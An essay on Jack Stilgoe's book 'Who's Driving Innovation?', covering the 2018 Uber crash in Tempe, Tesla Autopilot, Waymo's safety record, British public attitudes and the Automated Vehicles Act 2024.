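# Jack Stilgoe's "Who's Driving Innovation?": self-driving cars and the collaborative state

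## The author, the 2018 Uber crash and the ideas behind the book

*Who's Driving Innovation?* (2020), by Jack Stilgoe, is a short book about who decides how new technologies develop. Its main example is the self-driving car, whose software does all the driving, at least in some places and conditions. Stilgoe works at University College London in science and technology studies, which examines how science, technology and society shape one another, and previously led the Royal Society study that produced the report *The Scientific Century*. The Alan Turing Institute, the European Commission and Britain's Economic and Social Research Council supported the research for the book.

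Palgrave Macmillan published the e-book on 26 November 2019 and the paperback a week later, both with a 2020 copyright date. The book has 74 pages and five chapters, and belongs to Palgrave Policy Essentials, a series of short policy books for general readers. In *Let us take over!*, a review from the University of Vienna, Bornschlegl calls it a pamphlet that sets out a political programme with evidence chosen to fit, rather than an in-depth case study. Udo Pesch, who reviewed it for *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2021, thought most scholars of innovation would already know its insights but praised how Stilgoe had put them together.

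Stilgoe argues that new technologies have no fixed course, because people choose what to build, how to test it and whom it should serve. When companies make those choices alone, technology tends to reinforce existing inequalities. He therefore argues that governments should help steer innovation together with companies and the public, an arrangement he calls the collaborative state.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

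The first chapter begins with the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was 49. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crosswalk, when a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit her. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the software and take over when it failed.

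The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents to prevent repeats and does not assign legal fault. The agency adopted the report a week before Stilgoe's e-book came out, and some details in the two differ. For example, Stilgoe writes that Vasquez took the wheel a second before impact, but according to the car's data it was two hundredths of a second before.

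The radar first detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. Uber gave the NTSB data showing what the software did from then on.

| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
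| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software starts a gentle slowdown |
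| 0.02 | (none recorded) | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The changing labels made it harder for the software to predict Herzberg's movement. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no direction of travel. It then relied on the typical goal of the class it had just assigned. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane would probably follow the lane, while an unknown object had no goal and counted as stationary. A correct label would have only partly solved the problem, because the software also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such a pedestrian would cross, but only if it kept tracking the person and labelling them as a pedestrian.

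That left 1.2 seconds, and the brakes still did not come on. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or deceleration that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to check for a false alarm or let the safety driver step in. The driver heard no alert when this second began. Afterwards, the software would brake to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems.

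Preventing a crash therefore depended on Vasquez, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Six seconds before the impact, she looked down again for 5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause.

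The NTSB also listed contributing causes, most of which lay with Uber. The company had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which it said let it put more test cars on the road. Cameras in the cars filmed the drivers, but supervisors seldom looked at the footage, even though their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. The NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency, the well-documented tendency of people to watch a machine less closely the more reliably it works. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The agency blamed an inadequate safety culture for Uber's failings in assessing risk, overseeing its drivers and guarding against complacency.

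The other contributing causes were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. Arizona asked companies for a written statement only if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber's cars always had someone inside, so the company submitted nothing and no official reviewed its plans. The NTSB recommended that the state require companies to apply for permission to test and have experts judge the applications, which would include a plan for managing inattentive drivers.

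Prosecutors treated the company and the driver very differently. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and shut down its Arizona tests soon after the crash, Fortune (2019) reported. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", according to a letter quoted in Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, The Independent reported. Her offence was an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation, according to the law-journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

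### Proximate causes and distant choices

Crash investigators call the immediate errors "proximate causes". In this crash, Herzberg was in the road and Vasquez was not looking at it. Stilgoe accepts both causes but thinks an inquiry that stops there will miss what was new about the crash. He points to the "more distant choices about technology and how it should be developed" that lay behind the errors, above all Uber's choice to test quickly and cheaply because it believed it was in a race.

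Good evidence suggests that other choices would have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing body, restaged the crash with a real car and a dummy, the car either stopped in time or slowed substantially. In Uber's simulation of its revised software, from September 2018, the car braked more than 4 seconds before the point of impact. Uber had also trained its safety drivers to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks, as Herzberg was, but the software they were supervising made no allowance for such people.

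None of this clears Vasquez, since an attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash too. The earlier causes still matter in practice, because a company that replaces a distracted driver and changes nothing else gives the next driver the same monotonous job.

Stilgoe calls the wider failure a "tombstone mentality" (p. 4), which means regulating only after people have died. Pennsylvania fits this description, since it had no guidance for self-driving tests while Uber was running them in Pittsburgh before the crash, and the officials who wrote some in July 2018 told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced them. Arizona did less; its governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but as of the NTSB's report, other companies could still test there exactly as Uber had. California is the exception because it adopted testing rules in 2014, so the criticism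 applies to particular governments and not to American regulation as a whole.

### The ideas the book relies on

Stilgoe opposes technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. To a determinist, Uber's choices hardly matter, because some other company would have built much the same car and made much the same mistakes. In his 2018 paper *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe objected even to the word "self-driving", because people select the goals, build the machines and govern their use. He added that talk of technology with a will of its own typically disguises a libertarian, deregulatory agenda. This claim about motives is harder to establish, since a person can be a sincere determinist and favour strict regulation.

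If people shape technology, their designs can favour some groups over others. The political theorist Langdon Winner made this case in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", and Bornschlegl notes that Stilgoe takes up one of its examples, the mechanical tomato harvester. The machine handled fruit roughly, so breeders developed tougher tomatoes. It was expensive and paid for itself only on large farms, so many small growers gave up the crop and many pickers lost their work, without anyone having to intend it. An economist might answer that the size of farms and the price of labour caused the harm and the machine only passed it on. Winner would reply that the harvester suited large farms from the beginning, and that research aimed at small growers would have produced a different machine. Uber's software had a similar bias. Its design relied on people crossing at crosswalks, which put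 pedestrians at risk when they crossed elsewhere.

Such biases are difficult to catch in time. David Collingridge, also writing in 1980, argued that a technology is easiest to steer while it is new, when nobody yet knows its effects. By the time the effects are clear, money, habits and infrastructure have made it hard to change. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Uber rewrote its software within months of the crash, but a city that had rebuilt its streets around such cars could not undo the changes so quickly.

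Responsible innovation is an attempt to live with that dilemma. It asks researchers, companies and funders to consider a technology's purposes and effects, with the public, while it can still be changed. Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out a framework for it in 2013, with four parts:

- Anticipation means thinking through what could happen, including outcomes that nobody wants. Uber's training course shows that it had foreseen people crossing mid-block, but that foresight did not reach the software.
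- Reflexivity means that innovators examine their own assumptions and commitments, such as Uber's belief that it was in a race.
- Inclusion means giving a voice to people outside the project. Herzberg, as Stilgoe writes, "did not know that she was part of an experiment".
- Responsiveness is the capacity to change direction in the light of what the other three turn up. Uber showed it after the crash, when it put a second person back in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

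### The 2018 paper: who learns from a crash?

Stilgoe had developed much of this while writing about an earlier death. In May 2016 Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, when a white truck crossed the highway in front of him. Neither he nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer at 74 mph. Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that left Brown responsible for the driving, so by the usual definition the Tesla was not a self-driving car. But Stilgoe argues in *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that hype had lured Brown and many other drivers into treating their cars as self-driving. Brown had used Autopilot for 37 and a half minutes of his last journey, and his hands were off the wheel for 37 of them.

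In the 2018 paper, Stilgoe contrasts two kinds of learning. In fleet learning, each Tesla sends data to the company, which uses it to improve the software in all the others. Social learning is what a society learns from a new technology's trials and failures. Stilgoe argues that fleet learning was crowding out social learning, and calls the result a "privatization of learning". After Brown's death, Tesla changed Autopilot for every owner by wireless update. Public investigators had to rely on data that Tesla volunteered, and could establish that the car had failed to detect the truck but not why.

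Regulators also came to different conclusions from the same crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets vehicle standards, assessed Autopilot as a bundle of separate driver aids. It noted that the automatic braking was not designed for vehicles crossing the road ahead, and its main recommendation was that drivers should read their manuals. The NTSB went further and criticised a design that had let Brown stop paying attention for so long. Stilgoe sides with the NTSB. He uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" to describe how users take the blame when a machine fails. The phrase fits Vasquez's case at least as well as Brown's.

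Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the main opposing argument. He told critics that more than a million people a year die on the roads and that Autopilot would have saved about half of them if every car had it, so journalists who put people off the technology were "killing people". If that figure were right, the argument would be strong, because delay would lead to far more deaths than crashes like Brown's. Stilgoe replies that people reasonably care about more than the total number of deaths, including who controls a risk and whether it falls fairly. He also points out that Musk's rivals were less certain. Gill Pratt of Toyota thought that reasonable assurance of safety would take a trillion miles of testing. The second reply is stronger, since a regulator cannot weigh lives saved against lives lost while the company withholds the figures.

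Stilgoe proposes that companies share their data, as in aviation, where flight recorders let every airline learn from one airline's crash. The Tempe investigation partly supports him. Uber handed over a comprehensive record, so the NTSB could reconstruct each change of label and explain the failure, which nobody had been able to do for Brown's Tesla. Compulsory reporting is harder to get right. California required companies to report each "disengagement", a moment when the software gives up control or the safety driver takes it back. Tesla's report for 2016 covered only 550 miles by four test cars, although by then its customers had driven more than a billion miles on Autopilot. The NTSB also noted that a company can lower its count by setting its software to keep control for longer before handing over, which makes the tests more dangerous.

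## Were self-driving cars inevitable, and whose interests do they serve?

The middle three chapters of *Who's Driving Innovation?* turn from one company's choices to the industry's forecasts. Bornschlegl recalls that Uber, Waymo and Tesla announced year after year that self-driving cars would arrive soon. Such forecasts put pressure on regulators. If the cars are certain to come soon and will save lives, an official who asks for more evidence seems merely to be standing in the way. Stilgoe replies in the title of the second chapter, "Innovation Is Not Self-Driving".

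People who call self-driving cars inevitable may mean that the technology would work, that it would arrive by the promised dates, or that it was bound to take the form of company-owned cars for hire. Evidence since 2020 supports the first claim but gives little support to the other two.

### What "autonomous" leaves out

Stilgoe dislikes the word "autonomous" because it hides what the cars depend on. In an interview for the Wilson Center's *Smart Infrastructure for Smart Cars*, he cited the historian David Mindell, who has written that all supposedly autonomous systems need particular conditions around them. For example, robotaxis from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, use only roads the company has already mapped and stay inside a fixed boundary, Quartz (2026) reported. Remote staff help them when they get stuck. In San Antonio, an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded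 road and ended up in a creek, according to The New World's *Robotaxis*.

The cars also depend on how other people behave. Stilgoe told the Wilson Center that some developers would find it convenient if pedestrians were more predictable. He fears that cities will rebuild streets to suit the cars, make life harder for pedestrians and cyclists, and then find the change hard to undo. His example of such lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, is weak because the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence that rival layouts were better. Phoenix is a better example because most people there already need a car.

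He also doubted that companies could manage with existing infrastructure, even in the short term. Waymo's spread across ordinary American streets counts against that prediction. His claim that companies pick easy places is better supported. Waymo started in Phoenix, which he describes as one of the most "pedestrian-hostile" road environments in the United States, although it soon expanded to much denser San Francisco.

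In Chapter 4, Stilgoe criticises the trolley problem, a favourite topic in public debate about self-driving cars. In the original thought experiment, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the version for cars, the question is whom the software should hit if it must hit somebody. Stilgoe calls such puzzles "a convenient distraction" from what the technology cannot do and what its engineers should answer for (p. 45). The puzzle assumes that the car has correctly identified everyone in front of it and only has to choose whom to spare, whereas Uber's car never settled on a classification for Elaine Herzberg.

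A philosopher could answer that software routinely distributes risk, for instance through how much room it leaves a cyclist when there is a lorry on the car's other side. That is true, and engineers make those choices when they design the software. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking reduced false alarms but put pedestrians at greater risk, and nobody outside the company had asked its engineers to justify it.

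### Who gains

Stilgoe writes in chapter 3 that without outside involvement, science and technology "will tend to reinforce rather than close inequalities" (p. 32). One reason he gives is economies of scale (p. 29). Machine learning needs huge amounts of data and computing power, so companies that already have them pull further ahead, and the public has little oversight of the data they hold. Another reason is that companies can use the technology to replace workers. Uber's investment in self-driving taxis, for example, offered it a way to do without its low-paid drivers.

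In the Wilson Center interview, Stilgoe said that companies were relying on "trickle-down" innovation, in which rich people buy first and everyone else waits. He would start with disabled people, or with places that have little transport, and ask what kind of vehicle they need and who should own it.

The point about scale has held up well. DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo raised $5 billion of debt in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. Few companies could match that. But the claim is too strong as a general rule about technology, since private companies brought mobile phones to many poor countries that had never had a proper landline network.

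### The case for speed

Other supporters of self-driving cars begin, as Musk did, with the people whom human drivers kill. The journalist O'Malley (2026), in *Driverless cars are a progressive cause*, argues that critics leave out the harm caused by delay. Road crashes in Great Britain killed 1,538 people in 2025 and seriously injured almost 30,000. He writes that if a technology that could prevent some of this already exists, "people are dying unnecessarily" every day without it.

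O'Malley also thinks the cars would reduce inequality. Societies built around car ownership put anyone without a licence or a car at a disadvantage, and those people are disproportionately young, poor, elderly or disabled. The driver is the most expensive part of running a taxi or a bus. Without that cost, a village that now gets a few buses a day might have several an hour, and some through the night. He accepts that drivers will lose work and that governments should reduce the harm to them, but does not consider this a reason to slow the technology down.

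Lawrence Burns, a former head of research at General Motors who later advised Google's self-driving project, made the optimistic case in the book *Autonomy* (2018). He expected shared, electric self-driving cars to displace most private ones. Stilgoe reviewed the book in *Will the Wheels Come Off?*, granting that the achievements of Uber, Tesla and Waymo were extraordinary but calling Burns an unreliable guide to the future.

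### Does the technology work?

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and operated in 15 US metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). By the end of June its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that over that distance they had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had, which is about 3 crashes instead of 58.

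Waymo's researchers have also published peer-reviewed comparisons. The largest, by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 percent less frequent than with human drivers, and crashes that injured cyclists were 82 percent less frequent.

The most detailed independent check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. Until 2025, companies had to report even a scrape to the federal regulator, whereas human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the companies' descriptions of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

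The researchers began with 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024, involving Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others. After they removed those that happened off public roads, under human control or without a real crash, 736 remained that they could judge. They thought 159 of these were, or might be, serious enough to report. Waymo's cars with nobody at the wheel accounted for 64 of the 159, over about 50 million miles. For human drivers, they used police records and traffic estimates from the same urban areas, leaving out freeways because Waymo's cars did not yet use them without a driver.

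| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76 percent lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35 percent lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71 percent lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3 percent higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68 percent lower |

The Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes, so it means little. The total is more reliable, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent below the human rate. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in Phoenix and San Francisco than human drivers did, but weighting the human rates to match Waymo's mix of cities changes the gap only slightly, to about 67 percent.

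There is little data on particular kinds of crash. Waymo's cars drove into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but that figure is based on only two crashes. They had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than human drivers, but the margin of error is too wide to tell whether they did better or worse. They had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance.

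The study also depends on data from the company it assesses. No national rule makes operators report their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough of it to calculate a crash rate. The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tested how much that matters by having a language model classify crashes from the descriptions alone. Records of where the vehicles touched showed the self-driving car striking the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. In 46 percent of the crashes where the company had named a police agency elsewhere in its filing, the description never mentioned the police and the model classified the crash as too minor to report.

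This could have misled the IIHS researchers too. They found signs of police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes they had judged too minor to report. If that share held for Waymo's driverless cars, and all those crashes should have been counted, Waymo's rate would rise to about 2.3 per million miles, still more than 40 percent below the human rate.

There is more reason to discount the finding on injuries. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's rate of injury crashes 81 percent below the rate for human drivers, but nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside who could be hurt. Jang, who compared the more serious crashes of all operators, estimated that empty cars explained about 42 percent of the difference in how often a crash injured someone. O'Malley's remark in an earlier essay that "nobody is dying or getting hurt" is an overstatement, since 14 of the 64 crashes caused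 injuries, two of them serious.

Self-driving cars also did better under two other methods. Jang compared types of crash, which requires no mileage figures. In serious rear-end collisions, human drivers hit the car in front as often as they were hit from behind, while self-driving cars hit the car in front only about one-eighth as often as they were hit from behind. The other method uses insurance claims, so it doesn't rely on crash descriptions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers and 90 percent fewer than for people driving the newest cars.

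So Waymo's technology works in the cities and conditions the company has chosen, but that doesn't mean its rivals' does. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers. They found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than the human drivers, while those of Cruise, a General Motors company, crashed considerably more often.

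On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her along the road. Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging, and the regulator later fined the company. Cruise took its cars off the road that October, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money they would need and growing competition. Uber had already sold its self-driving unit to a start-up, Aurora, in December 2020.

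These failures complicate the argument about delay. In the four cities, human drivers were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles, so even perfect cars would have avoided only about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. Saving as many lives as O'Malley hopes would take much bigger fleets, and caution prevents that only if it delays them. Recklessness can delay them too, since Teoh and colleagues say the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down programmes. Still, the case against delay is far stronger for a company with Waymo's record than it was for Uber in 2018.

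### Did it arrive on time?

The companies predicted that self-driving cars would arrive much sooner than they did. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would have access to them within five years. Waymo opened its service to the public in 2020, and only in Phoenix. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. More than six years later, Waymo, the leading American operator, had 4,000.

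Stilgoe was therefore right to distrust the timetable, and a government that loosened its rules to meet that timetable would have gained nothing. But lateness is poor evidence that a technology will fail. In the book he pointed out that Musk's promises had not come true, and in 2026 he told The New World that robotaxis "might still just be a gimmick" in five years. His prediction is harder to believe now that Waymo gives so many rides. It gave 1,528,823 in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

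### Was its form fixed?

Stilgoe returned to the question of inevitability in an article in The Guardian on 2 February 2026. Highways News' *A fascinating social experiment* quotes it at length. He raised concerns about the safety of self-driving cars and their suitability for British roads, and wrote that "there was nothing inevitable about US cities becoming dominated by cars". He cited the historian Peter Norton, who has studied how the car lobby remade American streets.

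Norton's *Fighting Traffic* (2008) describes a time when most city people saw the street as a place to walk and play, and blamed drivers for the deaths there. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require a device in every car limiting it to 25 mph. Car dealers and manufacturers campaigned against the plan, and voters rejected it. The industry then promoted the idea of "jaywalking", which shifted the blame to pedestrians, and helped write traffic rules that kept them to crossings. Almost a century later, Uber's engineers built similar assumptions about pedestrians into their software.

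This history does not show that Americans could have done without the car, since nearly every rich country adopted it. But those countries gave it very different amounts of room, and Amsterdam gave it much less than Phoenix did. The same choice is open with self-driving cars. Stilgoe told the Wilson Center that planners in Singapore were ready to design a neighbourhood around them, that state-owned companies in China were developing roads and software together, and that Heathrow airport ran slow shuttles on tightly defined routes.

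O'Malley agrees with Stilgoe here. In *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style...* (2026), an essay on robotaxis and congestion, he captioned a picture of that future "This isn't inevitable".

The form that self-driving cars take matters partly because of traffic. Hubbard found that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California are without a passenger. Human taxi drivers also cruise between fares, but people driving their own cars do not. At that rate, a robotaxi travels about two miles for every mile with a passenger, which would raise Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study to roughly 2.6 per million miles with a passenger. That is still below the human rate of 4.06, but the empty miles would add a lot of traffic if robotaxis replaced private cars, and even more if they replaced buses.

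Stilgoe suggested to The New World that the most transformative version might be "a self-driving bus operating in a rather dull way on fixed routes". O'Malley's village bus is almost the same idea, but Waymo is spending its money on thousands more robotaxis for cities. O'Malley could fairly reply that software trained to drive cars may one day drive buses too. Even so, a public authority will probably have to ask and pay for a bus every few minutes in a small village.

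## The collaborative state: the proposal, its critics and its test in Britain

In the fifth and last chapter, Stilgoe moves from criticism to a proposal. He calls Silicon Valley's disruptive innovation "a bad model". A government that only approves or refuses what companies offer will get robotaxis wherever companies want to run them. As Bornschlegl describes the chapter, governments would lead instead, making flexible policies before harm occurs and involving the public in the decisions.

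### Policy as an experiment

Stilgoe describes this as "public policy as a form of grand experiment" (p. 58). For self-driving cars, a government would decide beforehand what it wants to learn, allow a trial small enough to stop, and change the rules based on the results. Arizona did none of this when Uber was testing there.

Stilgoe takes as his model the way Britain's National Health Service (NHS) governs medical innovation. In medicine, two decisions that people often merge when discussing transport are separate. A regulator decides whether a drug is safe and effective enough to go on sale. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence then judges whether it helps patients enough to justify its price, and can reject a safe drug as poor value.

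The comparison with medicine has limits. Patients in a drug trial have agreed to take part and can leave, but pedestrians cannot opt out of a trial on the streets they use. Stilgoe recognises this problem, writing that "experiments in public are also experiments on the public" (p. 59). Another difference is that the NHS pays for most of the medicines its patients use, so it can bargain over them. A transport authority that only licenses robotaxis can refuse them but cannot easily get a different service instead.

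The phrase "collaborative state" is older than Stilgoe's book. *The Collaborative State* (Parker and Gallagher, 2007) is a collection of essays for the think tank Demos on how schools, councils, health services and police could work with one another and with the people they serve. It is about public services rather than new technology, so the shared phrase is not evidence that Stilgoe took the idea from it. But it raises a difficulty, "murky accountabilities", that also applies to his version. When several bodies work together to cut crime, it is hard to tell which to credit or blame. Under Stilgoe's proposal, a government that had helped design Uber's trial would have had its own reasons to play down the crash.

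### What the reviewers thought

Stilgoe's publisher gathered endorsements from well-known writers, including Langdon Winner, whose work the book draws on. The economist Mariana Mazzucato, who has long argued that states should steer innovation, wrote that the book "puts forward a concrete proposal". Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, and the independent reviewers were more measured.

Bornschlegl, then a master's student researching semi-autonomous buses, found the criticism of companies convincing but the collaborative state vague, partly because the book is so short. He also doubted that experiments and public participation lead to good government by themselves. He suggested that weak regulation may be deliberate, because some governments prefer to serve private interests. Drawing on the sociologist Alexander Bogner, he added that experts who invite the public to a consultation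 tend to hear their own assumptions repeated, and he wondered whether people would ever take part on their own terms.

Udo Pesch's review, *The Ethical Challenges of Innovation* (2021), was warmer. He thought the book especially useful for teaching and saw lessons in it for ethicists of technology. He cites an article by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who treated nuclear power as a social experiment and asked under what conditions it would be acceptable. Stilgoe's proposal needs an answer to the same question for self-driving cars. Nobody can ask every pedestrian for consent, so it would have to come through elections, hearings or some other collective process.

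### Asking people as citizens

Stilgoe's later research partly answers the doubt about participation. Most surveys on self-driving cars ask people whether they would use one. *Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022), co-written by Stilgoe, asked 4,860 people in Britain what they wanted as citizens. The respondents were surveyed through online panels in late 2021, so even after quotas and weighting their answers may not match the views of the whole country.

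People supported developing the technology by 52 percent to 39. But 58 percent would be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving vehicle, and 71 percent expected the companies to be the main beneficiaries. The researchers listed seven possible uses, and only buses and small delivery pods were rated useful by a majority. More people rated self-driving taxis not useful than useful.

The researchers wrote their questions after a public dialogue and more than 50 interviews with experts, so experts helped choose the subjects. For a companion report, Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) put some of the same questions to 80 experts, most of whom had a role in developing the cars, and their answers were often very different from the public's. The experts were a convenience sample and almost 90 percent were male, so only the large differences mean much.

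| Statement | UK public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The cars should come only with clear majority support | 66 or 76 percent agree | 12 percent agree |
| Other road users must be able to tell when a car is driving itself | 86 percent agree | 46 percent agree |
| The cars should sometimes be allowed to break the formal rules of the road | 17 percent agree | 57 percent agree |
| The technology companies should do the regulating | 30 percent disagree | 77 percent disagree |

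The two reports give different figures for the public in the first row, but both are far from the experts' 12 percent. The experts opposed self-regulation much more strongly than the public did, so they were not asking for companies to be free to do as they choose.

The survey strengthens Bornschlegl's doubt about governments. Tennant and colleagues found that 73 percent of people wanted national governments to regulate the cars, yet 57 percent had little or no confidence in those governments to regulate the cars' introduction. The demand for majority support is also difficult to put into practice because, taken literally, it would let people who seldom need a taxi keep a useful service from people who are blind.

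Tennant and colleagues think discomfort with self-driving cars won't fade as people learn more about them, although companies often expect it to. Comfort had changed little across five surveys since 2015. But hardly anyone in Britain had ridden in a self-driving car by 2021, so those surveys could not show how riding in one would affect people's comfort.

### The Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has since provided a test of the proposal. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed a review by the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which began in 2018 and included three public consultations. Parliament passed the Act before any company in Britain had carried paying passengers without a driver, whereas a tombstone mentality would have meant waiting for deaths before regulating.

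Under the Act, ministers must set safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting, but it is lower than many people want. In the *Driverless Futures?* survey, 61 percent wanted cars that were much safer than the safest human driver or that never caused a serious collision.

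The Act also makes a company legally responsible for how each authorised car drives. While the software is in control, prosecutors cannot charge the person in the driving seat with careless or dangerous driving, though that person must take over when the car gives adequate warning. If nobody in the car has the role of taking over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. A 2018 law lets injured people claim from the car's insurer, which can then claim against the manufacturer.

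The Act provides for inspectors to investigate serious incidents. They can demand evidence, and their job is to find causes rather than assign blame, much like NTSB investigators. Companies commit a crime if they give regulators false safety information or withhold information they should disclose. The Act also lets ministers restrict marketing that could make drivers think an ordinary car can drive itself, the confusion that Stilgoe blamed for Joshua Brown's trust in Autopilot. Much of this is close to what Stilgoe asked for in 2018.

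However, the government also had economic aims. According to TfL, which runs London's transport, ministers wanted the Act to put Britain at the forefront of investment and technology as well as regulation. The Department for Transport therefore promotes the industry it also regulates. In June 2025 it brought forward small pilots without safety drivers to spring 2026, well before the full Act is expected to take effect in the second half of 2027.

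### Fifteen cars in London

No pilot of that kind had begun by the autumn. In August 2026, TfL approved a more modest one-year trial of up to 15 cars with drivers, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Uber and the British company Wayve started the service on 3 September. Wayve's software drives an electric Ford under the supervision of a licensed private hire driver. Passengers pay the usual fare and can choose an ordinary car instead, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. Kersley (2026) reported in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* that the service launched with 12 cars, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers.

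This is a small, reversible trial of the kind Stilgoe recommends. Passengers can choose whether to take part, but pedestrians, like Elaine Herzberg, cannot. The driver has the same monotonous job that Rafaela Vasquez had in Tempe. The Act protects the person behind the wheel from prosecution only when an authorised car is driving itself, so the driver in this trial remains legally responsible even while software is driving the car.

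In the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*, Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher, welcomed the trial for the evidence it could produce. He had told the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, that nobody could assume technology tested elsewhere was ready for London. But 15 cars will produce very few crashes to study. If each drove 40,000 miles in the year, they would cover 600,000 miles in total. Human drivers in the four American cities that the IIHS studied would have had two or three crashes over that distance, too few for a useful comparison.

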